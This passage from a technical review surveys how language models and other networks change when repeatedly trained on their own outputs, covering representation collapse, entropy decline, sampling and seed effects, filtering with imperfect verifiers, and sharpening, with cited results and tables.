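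Their explanation is that networks reuse old features that are good enough for the new data, even if better ones exist. To test this, they trained networks on altered data and then on normal data, and fitted a linear probe to the features after each stage. Early features that gave the probe only about 30 per cent accuracy did little lasting harm, presumably because the network replaced them. Early features that gave about 60 per cent markedly lowered final accuracy.

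The networks that kept mediocre features also spread their representations over more directions than the healthy networks did. Higher rank went with worse generalization, the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found. A network may need many directions because it has learned a wide range of useful features, or because its features are so specific that it needs more of them to tell inputs apart.

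Igl and colleagues applied repeated self-distillation to reinforcement learning. The agent trains normally for a while, then a newly initialized student learns to imitate it, replaces it and continues training. This improved performance on unseen levels of several video games. In a climbing game, test performance rose although training performance did not, which is consistent with the idea that the student had learned better features for the same behaviour. The students also trained on the game's rewards during imitation, and results were worse when the rewards were left out. The experiment therefore supports repeated fresh starts in a loop anchored by rewards, but is weaker evidence about a loop that uses only the model's own outputs.

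In Kumar and colleagues' grid world, rank still fell even when training restarted from fresh weights, because a fresh start removes only what the weights carry over. The student still trains on the teacher's predictions, so any pattern that shrinks in those predictions also shrinks in the student's targets.

### Why a slowly updated teacher can produce constant features

Some self-supervised methods, which learn features without labels, run self-distillation continuously instead of in separate rounds. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's recent weights. The two networks receive different views of the same input, such as two crops of a photograph, and the student learns to predict the teacher's output.

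If the student and teacher both give the same constant output for every input, the student matches the teacher perfectly but has learned nothing about the inputs. A fixed teacher whose outputs differ between inputs prevents this, because a constant student would make errors. When the teacher follows the student, both can drift towards a constant output.

*dIon* (2026), a method for analysing mass spectra whose design is based on an earlier image method called DINO, uses two safeguards against collapse. Each network assigns every input a set of probabilities over many outputs. A balancing step spreads the teacher's assignments for a batch of inputs across all the outputs, so the inputs cannot all be assigned to the same one. But the assignments would also be balanced if every input got the same even split, such as 25 per cent for each of four outputs. A low temperature prevents this second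 kind of collapse by concentrating each assignment on a few outputs. With both safeguards, the teacher has to give different inputs different assignments. Stable training still required careful tuning of the temperature and the speed at which the teacher changes.

Collapse can also appear after a long period of apparently healthy training. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* trained vision transformers, a type of image network, for 1,200 passes through the data. When the student had to predict only the output of the teacher's final block, the effective rank of its features collapsed after about 200 passes and the features became less useful for classification. Training remained stable when the student had to predict the outputs of blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12. Early blocks probably help because their outputs stay closer to the image and are therefore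 less likely to become constant.

### Looking for drift before the model fails

Features might change well before ordinary test scores reveal a problem. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, looked for such warning signs in language models that train repeatedly on generated text. One measure was the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions on a fixed set of prompts. The other was representation drift,

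‖z_new − z_old‖² / ‖z_old‖²,

where z is the average of the last hidden layer over the same prompts, and the drift values are averaged over several recent generations.

In five runs with a small model on simple children's stories, entropy and drift both declined before the models visibly failed. Zhang treats the decline as a warning, dated mainly from when entropy falls below half its starting value. Visible failure means that perplexity, a measure of prediction error on real text, rises to more than five times its lowest earlier value and stays high. The warning preceded failure in every run, by a median of two generations.

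The lead depends heavily on these thresholds, as Zhang's results for GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, show. The table compares the main loop with one that always included 10 per cent real text.

| Generation | Entropy, main loop | Perplexity, main loop | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
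| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the main loop, entropy fell below half in generation 4, three generations before perplexity passed five times its minimum. But perplexity had already doubled by generation 4, so a stricter definition of failure, such as a doubling, would leave no lead. The same entropy threshold would have given a false alarm in the loop with 10 per cent real text, where entropy dropped below half in generation 2 and then recovered without a collapse. The stronger evidence for an early signal is that entropy fell in the main loop's first two generations while perplexity was still improving.

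Falling drift is also ambiguous, because it means only that successive models have become more alike, as they would if the loop were settling at a good solution. Averaging over prompts can hide changes too. If the features for half the prompts move in one direction and the rest move equally far in the opposite direction, the measured drift is zero.

Zhang also claims that models become harder to repair before they visibly fail. To test this, Zhang took snapshots from one run and trained them further on generated text with a little real text added. With 0.5 per cent real text and a short training period, perplexity fell to 63.9 for generation 2, 57.3 for generation 4, 92.0 for generation 6 and 123.9 for generation 8. Recovery was slightly easier at generation 4 than at generation 2, and became harder only from generation 6, the median generation at which models visibly failed. With 10 per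 cent real text and four times as many steps, all four snapshots recovered to a perplexity between 37 and 41, so the collapsed models could still learn.

A controller that reduced the share of generated text as entropy fell prevented collapse in all five runs of the small model. A constant share of 27 per cent did the same, with slightly lower perplexity (10.9 compared with 11.9). Zhang chose 27 per cent afterwards to match the controller's average, and argues that a controller would be more useful when the right share is unknown.

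Very few studies measure features directly over many rounds. Mobahi and colleagues recorded accuracy and loss over chains of more than ten rounds, Pham and colleagues compared outputs over three rounds, and Zhang leaves effective rank to future work. Some newer studies of language models measure features, but only at the start and end of training. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a teacher that was a further-trained version of the same model. The student's CKA with its starting point was 0.990 in the least similar layer. Even a score this high, which would normally suggest little change, does not rule out the loss of a feature, because the two-feature example above scored higher after losing one entirely.

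*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* tracked individual features across 12 layers and 120 passes through the data in one ordinary training run. It found that CKA captured the general trend but missed the different paths that single features took. Applying the same method to successive students would show whether each round of self-distillation adds features, as the multi-view theory predicts, or removes the rare ones.

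## Why training on sampled outputs narrows a language model

Most self-distillation loops for language models train on sampled answers, which introduces randomness that the regression theory leaves out. Sampling settings, such as the temperature, also change which answers appear. The randomness can narrow a model's outputs over many rounds, usually slowly, and the settings can narrow them within a few rounds.

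### Why exact samples have no average effect

Training on a sampled answer y with cross-entropy adjusts the model's weights to raise log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives that answer. This does not necessarily make the model more confident, even though it samples its likely answers most often, because the average change also depends on the size of each update. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time, and a single score, the log of the odds of A, determines the choice. Training on a sampled A raises the score in proportion to 0.4, and training on a sampled B lowers it in proportion to 0.6. The average change is therefore proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

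The same cancellation happens with any number of answers:

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The first sum is the average push over the model's own samples, and it is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, conclude from this identity that self-training does not inherently sharpen a model. If a model steadily grows more confident, some part of the training loop must violate the identity's assumptions.

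Those assumptions are strict. The samples must come from the model's exact distribution, at a temperature of 1 and with no tokens excluded. The loss must use the full log-probability of each answer. *SPECTRUM* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing it by the answer's length, as many training programs do, can break the identity. The result also covers only the average gradient at the weights that produced the samples, so any particular batch still moves the model.

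*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the outcome as a random walk through parameter space, where the number of samples determines the size of each step. With infinitely many samples, every model would match its predecessor and the walk would stop. Kernel regression with a fixed penalty, by contrast, keeps shrinking the same weak patterns in every run.

### How finite samples lose rare answers

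The simplest student sets its probabilities equal to the frequencies in its training sample. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 1 per cent and the student trains on 100 samples, the answer appears in none of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37. If it doesn't appear, the student gives it a probability of zero, and so does every later student.

Averaged over many runs, however, the answer's probability stays at 1 per cent. Out of 100 such loops, about 37 lose the answer in the first generation, and in the other 63 its probability averages 1.6 per cent. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the answer's frequency keeps changing at random until it reaches zero or one. An answer that starts at 1 per cent eventually disappears in 99 per cent of runs and displaces every other answer in the remaining 1 per cent.

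This can take a long time. If the original data contain λ copies of an answer, the probability that it survives k generations is at least

1 − exp(−λ g_k),

where g₁ = 1 and each later value is g_k = 1 − exp(−g_{k−1}). An answer with one copy survives ten generations with a probability of about 16 per cent. With ten copies the figure is at least 82 per cent. An answer with 100 copies survives a hundred generations with a probability of at least 86 per cent. The time to forget an answer therefore grows roughly in proportion to how often it first appeared.

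A measure of overall diversity is the chance that two independent samples differ, which equals 1 − Σp². Resampling raises the expected value of each p² by p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of samples. Adding these increases up gives

expected diversity after one generation = (1 − 1/n) × current diversity.

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, equates this process with the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, which describes how a finite population loses gene variants by chance. Expected diversity halves in about 69 generations with 100 samples per generation, and in about 2,080 with 3,000. With 3,000 samples, this kind of loss therefore could not explain a large decline in five rounds.

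The relevant sample size, n, may be much smaller than the dataset, though. Many loops sample one answer to each of thousands of questions, so n is 1 for each question. A student that fitted every question separately and exactly would assign probability 1 to each sampled answer after one round. Fine-tuning avoids this because it moves the model only part of the way towards each answer, and because all the questions share the same weights.

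Real networks also do not copy frequencies exactly. In Gilestro's experiments, networks that generate sequences assigned some probability to sequences absent from their training data, so they collapsed more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator concentrated probability on its most common outputs and collapsed faster.

Suresh and colleagues consider a loop that fits a bell curve to n samples, draws n new samples from the fitted curve and repeats. With the standard correction for sample size, each fit estimates the previous curve's variance correctly on average, but the variance still tends to zero in every run, over a number of generations roughly proportional to n. The average across runs stays constant only because a few runs have very large variances for a while.

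### When random updates lower entropy

Language models learn through gradient steps rather than by copying frequencies. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that samples new answers from the current model at every step and takes one gradient step on them. These gradient steps average to zero, so the expected weights after each step equal the current weights, which makes the sequence of weights a martingale.

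Entropy can still fall, because it is not a linear function of the weights. Huang and colleagues prove that if entropy is concave along every update, meaning that its graph bends downwards, then expected entropy cannot rise, and it strictly falls if the updates vary at all. For the model that answers A 60 per cent of the time, with a learning rate of 1, sampling A raises the probability of A to 69 per cent and sampling B lowers it to 45 per cent. Entropy starts at 0.673 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and becomes 0.618 after A or 0.688 after B. The average, weighted by how often each answer is sampled, is 0.646.

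The concavity condition can fail when a model is confident. If A starts at 95 per cent, the same calculation gives an average entropy of 0.200 nats, slightly above the starting 0.199. In this two-answer model, the graph stops bending downwards once the favoured answer's probability exceeds about 82 per cent. Language models are often more confident than that about their next token, so the restriction matters in practice.

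For plain gradient descent, the fall that the theorem guarantees in one step is

(μη²/2m) × F.

Here η is the learning rate, m the number of samples in the step, F the variance of the push from a single sample, and μ a lower bound on how strongly the entropy graph bends downwards. Halving the learning rate cuts the guaranteed fall in entropy to a quarter, and doubling the number of samples cuts it in half.

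Huang and colleagues ran this loop on school mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, and the model's entropy trended downwards. They also reversed the training signal, so that each step made the sampled answers less likely. The theorem still predicts a fall in entropy in this case, because the average push is still zero. Most steps tended to raise entropy, as one would expect when likely answers receive most of the penalties, but occasional large drops pulled it down.

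### What sharpened a model over five rounds

Sumit and colleagues looked for the causes of sharpening in a training loop closer to ordinary practice. In each round, Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions once, and they fine-tuned it on its answers for two passes. The fine-tuned model then answered the questions in the next round. After five rounds, they compared the final model with the original on 600 separate multiple-choice questions. They repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

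The model's accuracy barely changed, falling from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent. But the average entropy of its next-token predictions, measured on the answers it generated for training, fell by 60 per cent over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. High confidence also became a less reliable sign of a correct answer. On the fifth of test questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent.

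Two features of the loop break the conditions for a zero average push. One is top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, here 95 per cent. If one token reaches that level alone, the sampler always picks it. This happened at 73 per cent of steps in the starting model and 90 per cent after five rounds, so the training data became sharper as the model did. The other is the second pass over the sampled answers. By then the model has already moved towards them, so they are no longer a fresh sample from its current distribution.

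The table shows what happened when Sumit and colleagues changed these features. Entropy kept per round is the average ratio of each round's entropy to the previous round's. Drift is the model's average confidence minus its accuracy on the test questions. The starting model was far too confident, so they first corrected its confidence with a fixed temperature and kept that correction for later rounds. A positive drift therefore means overconfidence that developed during those rounds.

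| Loop | Entropy kept per round | Drift after five rounds | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: top-p sampling, two passes | 0.795 | +0.049 | 3 |
| No top-p, two passes | 0.856 | +0.026 | 1 |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 0.881 | −0.003 | 3 |
| Top-p sampling, one pass | 0.944 | −0.017 | 3 |
| No top-p, one pass | 1.003 | −0.073 | 1 |
| Half reference answers, two passes | 1.313 | −0.190 | 3 |

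Repeated fitting caused most of the sharpening, and top-p sampling caused the rest. The amount of training is only part of the reason repeated fitting has this effect, because two passes over half the answers (third row) took as many steps as one pass over all of them but reduced entropy more. Without repeated fitting or top-p sampling, entropy barely changed, from 0.292 nats at the start to 0.296 after four rounds, though this result comes from one seed.

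The flat entropy is compatible with Huang and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees a fall only where the concavity condition holds. This model usually gave one next token such a high probability that the condition may often have failed. Even a guaranteed fall could be too small to see in four rounds. Huang and colleagues' loop also differs in sampling from the updated model at every step, so random changes can build on one another. Sumit and colleagues sample once per round, so if the weights drift during a pass, training on the remaining answers moves them back, on average, towards the model that produced those answers. A longer experiment with several seeds would show whether the entropy stays flat or declines very slowly.

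The reference-data loop replaced half of the model's answers with correct answers from the question sets. This prevented narrowing but overcorrected. Entropy on the model's generated answers roughly tripled over four rounds, and the model became strongly underconfident on the test questions. Its accuracy was 56.9 per cent, about the same as in the standard loop, but its most confident answers stayed nearly as reliable as at the start.

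A single temperature per round corrected most of the distortion. Sumit and colleagues chose it so that the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the corrected starting model. This requires no labels. In the reference-data loop, the correction lowered the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.192 to 0.074, the same as in the corrected starting model.

However, entropy on generated text differs from confidence on a test. The loop with flat entropy still ended up somewhat underconfident, as did loops that trained on two or four different answers to each question. Training on two answers also made confidence a better guide to which answers were right. The comparison covers only one small model, so the relative importance of the causes may differ in larger models or with longer answers.

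### More correct programs, fewer kinds of program

Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can improve its accuracy while narrowing the range of its correct answers. Long and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, for five rounds on its own solutions to 291 basic Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. In each round, the model trained for one pass on 16 solutions per problem, including the wrong ones. The researchers then sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 other problems.

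The share of correct samples, pass@1, rose from 37.94 to 41.45 per cent, but the number of different correct programs per problem fell from 12.8 to 8.5. To count them, Long and colleagues compared the programs' syntax trees, which represent the code's structure without its formatting, and ignored differences in local variable names where they could do so safely. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, pass@64, also fell slightly, from 72.0 to 70.4 per cent.

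Pass@k does not measure the variety of a model's correct solutions, even when it is reported for every k. If a model solves a problem with probability a on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ, which depends only on a and k. Suppose two models each solve a problem 40 per cent of the time. When they succeed, one always writes the same program, and the other chooses equally among ten. Their pass@k values are identical, but four correct samples contain one program from the first model and an average of about 3.4 different programs from the second. Long and colleagues found that the average number of different programs in four correct samples fell from 3.36 to 2.86 over the five rounds.

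The sampling settings probably contributed to the loss. The loop generated its training data at a temperature of 0.8, with the same 95 per cent top-p limit as in the trivia experiment. A temperature of 0.8 raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25. If a model prefers one token to another by 60 to 40, the ratio in the training data will be about 62 to 38. If each student reproduced its training data exactly, the ratio would reach about 78 to 22 after five rounds. This sharpening compounds even without randomness, much as shrinkage does in kernel regression. Fine-tuning follows the data only partly, however, and Long and colleagues did not measure how much of the loss came from these settings.

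A proposed remedy, SPECTRUM, temporarily alters the model while it generates training data. Before each round, SPECTRUM uses 50 fixed reference solutions to find which directions in some of the model's internal signals most affect its errors. It leaves those directions unchanged and weakens the others by up to half. After generation, it restores the original weights and trains the model on everything the altered version wrote.

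| Result with 64 samples per problem | Starting model | Ordinary loop | SPECTRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (%) | 37.94 | 41.45 | 40.33 |
| pass@64 (%) | 72.00 | 70.40 | 72.60 |
| Different correct programs per problem | 12.80 | 8.51 | 11.51 |

SPECTRUM kept 90 per cent of the original variety, compared with 66 per cent in the ordinary loop, but gave up about a third of the gain in pass@1. A cruder method that used the same reference solutions but entirely removed the less sensitive half of the directions also kept only 66 per cent, so access to those solutions does not by itself explain the difference in variety.

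The benefit was weaker on other benchmarks. With four correct samples per problem, SPECTRUM's model wrote 0.08 more distinct programs than the ordinary loop's model on HumanEval+ and 0.10 more on introductory APPS problems. Its pass@1 was 1.5 and 1.2 points lower, respectively. Each version of the five-round loop ran only once, so the reported error ranges reflect the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs. Programs with different syntax trees can also implement the same algorithm, so the counts may overstate the variety of algorithms.

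### How one round can increase diversity

Zhang and colleagues' simple self-distillation for code, which also trains on unchecked answers, had the opposite effect on diversity. In their 30-billion-parameter model, pass@5 rose more than pass@1, from 53.5 to 71.6 per cent overall and from 31.1 to 54.1 per cent on hard problems. All six models tested improved in pass@1 on the main benchmark, although one lost a little in pass@5 on an older set of problems.

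The method's sampling settings are chosen to break the conditions under which self-training has no effect on average. The best setting in one search used a temperature of 2 and kept only the ten most likely tokens. The high temperature spreads probability more evenly among the tokens that are kept, and the cut-off excludes poor tokens.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "fork", such as the start of a function, several continuations can lead to valid solutions. At a "lock", such as a variable name that the syntax requires, only one token is right. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but also reduces variety at forks, and a high temperature does the reverse. Training on the altered samples can remove unlikely tokens at locks while keeping several options open at forks. Changing the temperature of the untrained model could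 not achieve this, and its pass@1 stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 per cent at every temperature tested, compared with 55.3 per cent after training.

The original paper's main experiment had only one round. Long and colleagues adapted the method to their five-round loop, sampling from at most 20 tokens at a temperature of 1.5, with a top-p limit of 80 per cent. The table compares this adapted version with the other loops, using 16 test samples per problem. "Programs" is the number of different correct programs per problem.

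| Round | Ordinary: pass@1 (%) | Ordinary: programs | High temperature: pass@1 (%) | High temperature: programs | SPECTRUM: pass@1 (%) | SPECTRUM: programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.92 | 4.02 | 37.81 | 3.99 | 37.92 | 4.02 |
| 1 | 38.42 | 3.81 | 37.80 | 3.85 | 37.84 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 39.15 | 3.63 | 36.81 | 3.71 | 38.36 | 3.77 |
| 3 | 39.65 | 3.37 | 36.60 | 3.72 | 39.05 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 40.79 | 3.19 | 37.09 | 3.75 | 39.78 | 3.59 |
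| 5 | 41.30 | 3.09 | 35.96 | 3.71 | 40.18 | 3.61 |

High-temperature sampling preserved the most variety but lowered accuracy. These results do not support the idea that the large gain from one round will keep accumulating. But they do not refute the original result, because Long and colleagues used a much smaller model and different problems, and did not tune the method in the same way.

### From model collapse to accumulating data

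Concern about recursive training grew after Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse. In the simplest version of their loop, each generation's output replaces all the previous training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that people more often add generated data to their existing data, and compared the two policies.

In one experiment, researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each generation of models started from random weights. When generated stories replaced the old dataset, the error on unseen real stories rose from generation to generation. When generated stories were added to the original ones and all earlier output, the error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset does not explain most of this difference, because models trained on equally large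 datasets of purely generated text still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed linear regression in which every generation adds fresh noise to its predecessor's predictions. If each generation's data replace the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, generation i adds only about 1/i² as much error as the first, because its output makes up a shrinking share of the dataset. After 100 generations, the total error is 100 times the first generation's with replacement and about 1.6 times with accumulation. If the datasets grow at the same rate as in accumulation but contain only newly generated data, the added error falls as 1/i. The total is then about 5.2 times the first generation's error after 100 generations and keeps growing without limit.

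A model can still lose detail when its error is bounded. In the same study, image generators trained on photographs of faces slowly got worse even when data accumulated. The faces they produced still differed in major ways, such as gender, but no longer showed details such as glasses.

Gilestro later calculated how much diversity a fixed supply of real data preserves when generated data are replaced each generation. If a student that copies frequencies receives m real samples per generation, and these are a small minority of its data, its diversity settles at about

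2m/(2m + 1)

of the diversity in the real data. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds, and ten keep 95 per cent, regardless of how many generated samples surround them. The number of real samples matters here, and their share does not. This differs from the regression results, which often call for at least half the weight on real labels, because regression measures the average error and Gilestro's formula measures only the spread of probability over different outputs.

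Protecting one rare item takes far more real data than protecting overall diversity. An item with frequency p appears at least once among m real samples with probability of about 1 − e^(−mp). If it makes up one in 10,000 real examples, it has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a generation that adds 10,000 new ones. Data from the relevant topic help much more than general data. In a simulation with ten topics, using all the real data on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the same amount over all ten preserved 7 per cent.

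### Fast collapse from reused random numbers

The slow rates in these theories are hard to reconcile with experiments in which language models begin to repeat phrases within ten generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trace some fast collapses to the software that generates the text. Computers produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, setting one seed for a whole batch gives every prompt in the batch the same random draws. If the researcher reuses that seed, the same draws also recur in every generation.

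To pick a token, vLLM draws a random number x for every token in the vocabulary, then chooses the one with the largest ratio of probability to x. A small x therefore favours a token. If a token has probability p, it wins in a share

exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

of prompts, averaged over the other tokens' draws. With x = 0.1, a token with a probability of 20 per cent wins about 67 per cent of the time. If every prompt shares this draw, the token appears in far too many of the training texts. Suppose training raises its probability to 30 per cent. When the same draw returns, the token wins about 79 per cent of the time, and the next round of training raises its probability again. A new draw would favour it only by chance.

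Liu and Han tested this in loops that each trained on 2,100 generated texts per generation and always started from the same base model. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were unique in the third generation. This share began at 98 per cent or more in every case.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed for all prompts, repeated every generation | 15% | 5% |
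| Same seed for all prompts, new every generation | 95% | 98% |
| Different seed for each prompt, repeated every generation | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Different seed for each prompt, new every generation | 99.9% | 100% |

The fast loss occurred only when the random draws were both shared between prompts and repeated across generations. With a repeated shared seed, seven models from five families fell to between 4.5 and 38 per cent in three generations, while all seven stayed at 98 per cent or above with independent seeds. Using a new shared seed each generation did not fully prevent problems. In StableLM-3B, the meaningless phrase "British Army Chief General" appeared in the fourth generation and had spread to 15 per cent of texts by the eighth.

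Repeated training eventually builds this narrowing into the model's weights. After three generations that reused one seed for all prompts, every text from StableLM-2-1.6B contained the same phrase. When Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed, the same weights produced much more varied text, but the phrase still appeared in 46 per cent of the texts.

Recursive training was still harmful with independent seeds. Five of the eight models in the self-training experiments changed slowly, as the theory of gradual error suggests. The other three became incoherent within three generations, which the count of unique sequences did not reveal because nonsense can be highly varied. Most results come from one run per setting, on models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the rapid loss of coherence did not appear in runs at a temperature of 0.7.

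It is unclear how many published collapses have this cause. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in one peer-reviewed experiment with Gemma-2-27B. In one released set of the experiment's generated data, three quarters of the entries were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times, close to the 64 copies that a single batch with a shared seed would produce. They did not determine how much this affected the experiment's conclusions.

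## What filtering the outputs adds

When a model trains on exact samples of its own answers, the log-likelihood gradients from likely and unlikely answers cancel on average, but filtering the answers breaks this cancellation. If the filter accepts an answer y with probability r(y), the average gradient over accepted answers is the gradient of log Z, where Z is the share of the model's answers that pass. Training on filtered outputs therefore raises the pass rate. Whether it also raises accuracy depends on how closely passing the filter correlates with being correct.

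### Repeated selection with a fixed score

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe the answers that pass one round of filtering by

p(y) × r(y) / Z,

where p(y) is the teacher's probability for the answer. If each student reproduces this distribution exactly and the score r never changes, the scores compound. After t rounds the probabilities are proportional to

p₀(y) × r(y)ᵗ,

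where p₀ is the starting model.

A perfect pass/fail filter has its full effect in one ideal round, because r is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and 1ᵗ and 0ᵗ are the same for every t. Suppose a model writes three correct programs with probabilities of 10, 20 and 10 per cent and fails the rest of the time. After one round, the probabilities are 25, 50 and 25 per cent, so the second program is still twice as likely as each of the others. Later rounds change nothing because every output already passes. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove a similar result for an ideal step of reinforcement learning, which multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor. In practice, sampling noise shifts the proportions among correct answers just as it does without a filter, so a correctness check removes errors without protecting variety.

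STaR and ReST-EM are early language-model loops that filter outputs by correctness. In practice, such loops can gain over several rounds because each round of fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way toward the filtered outputs, and because training on some problems helps with others. If a model solves a hard problem 1 per cent of the time, 16 attempts have a 15 per cent chance of producing a correct solution to train on. If training on other problems raises the success rate to 5 per cent, that chance rises to 56 per cent. STaR also addresses the shortage of correct solutions to hard problems by showing the model the answer when it fails. Checking only the final answer, however, accepts faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly.

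An imperfect filter can help for many rounds and then do harm. Suppose it accepts the right answer 90 per cent of the time, a common mistake 30 per cent of the time, and a rare mistake every time. The table shows how the probability of each answer changes over the rounds, in per cent.

| Round | Right answer | Common mistake | Rare mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 59.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 65.8 | 32.4 | 1.8 |
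| 5 | 95.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 82.9 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| 50 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 82.9 |

Accuracy peaks at round five and then falls, but the pass rate rises throughout, from 55 to 98 per cent, so it can't be used to detect the decline. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar problem in loops where a model checks and refines its answers. These loops stall when the verifier's scores rise but accuracy does not.

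### When the score is the model's own confidence

A filter can also use the model's own probability for each answer as the score. One round then squares the probabilities and rescales them. Answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round, and to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. Because the score sharpens along with the model, the exponent on the original probabilities doubles every round, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. If the starting model supplied the score in every round, the exponent would rise by only 1 each time, and reaching 0.87 would take three rounds instead of two.

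The model receives no outside information in either case. If the answer with probability 0.5 is right, the model improves. If the answer with probability 0.3 is right, its probability falls to 0.11 in two rounds, while the wrong answer that started at 0.5 becomes more likely, just as it would if it were right.

Accuracy can still rise. Suppose the model has these same three probabilities on every question, and its most probable answer is right on 70 per cent of questions, its second most probable on 20 per cent and its third on 10 per cent. A single sampled answer is right 43 per cent of the time at the start, 52 per cent after one round and 63 per cent after two, approaching 70 per cent with further rounds. But the model does worse on questions where its most probable answer is wrong. Where the second most probable answer is right, the chance that ten samples include it falls from 97 per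 cent at the start to 70 per cent after two rounds.

Fixed and moving scores also respond differently to noise. If two answers are nearly tied and sampling noise puts the less likely one ahead, a score from the original model still ranks the original leader higher and can restore its lead, whereas a score from the current model ranks the new leader higher and makes the change persist. Scoring with a frozen copy of the original model therefore helps limit random drift, even though the copy contains no information that the starting model lacked.

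### The sharpening account of self-improvement

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use this effect to explain how a model can improve without outside feedback. They call the effect sharpening, and define it as moving probability towards the answers that the base model scores highest. Their simplest score is the base model's log-probability for the whole answer. The explanation depends on checking being easier than generating, since a model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most likely answer is computationally intractable in the worst case.

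Greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose an answer starts with A 60 per cent of the time and with B 40 per cent of the time. A has two equally likely continuations, so each complete answer starting with A has a probability of 0.30. B has one continuation with a probability of 0.9, which gives a complete answer with a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it misses this answer. Once a single complete answer has a probability above one half, greedy decoding always finds it, so training only needs to sharpen the model to that point.

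One way to do this is to sample N answers to each question, keep the one the base model rates most likely and fine-tune on it. The number of samples needed depends on coverage, which Huang, Block and colleagues measure by the average of

1 / (base model's probability of its most likely answer).

If that answer has a probability of 1 per cent, it takes about 100 samples on average to see it once. Any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities provably needs a number of samples at least proportional to this average in the worst case. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can need far fewer when the model has a suitable structure.

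Reinforcement learning can also use confidence directly as the reward. If the reward is the base model's log-probability and a penalty of strength β discourages departures from the base model, the ideal result is proportional to

(base probability)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, the exponent is 2, the same as one round of the confidence filter above. A weaker penalty sharpens the distribution more, and as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the base model's most likely answer.

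In tests on mathematics, logic and science questions, choosing the most likely of 50 answers beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It did not beat step-by-step choice when the base model was too weak at the task for its probabilities to be a good guide, or when the selection favoured short answers that left out useful reasoning. Huang, Block and colleagues then trained models on the selected answers for some of the most promising combinations. Compared with step-by-step choice by the original model, accuracy rose by a relative 19 per cent for Phi-3.5-Mini on the MATH benchmark, 12 per cent on a logic task and 2 per cent on school arithmetic. Mistral-7B gained 9 per cent on MATH, with a standard deviation of more than 5. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run and one round of training, so they are closer to an upper estimate than to a typical result.

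*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) extends the theory to many rounds. The result of a single update depends heavily on the quality of the starting model, but over repeated rounds the influence of a poor start decays exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n samples. In the paper's analysis, this happens because the updates move the model towards internal stability and consistency. Consistency is a useful target when a model's errors are scattered and its correct answers agree, but a model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

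### Why an imperfect verifier's gains level off or reverse

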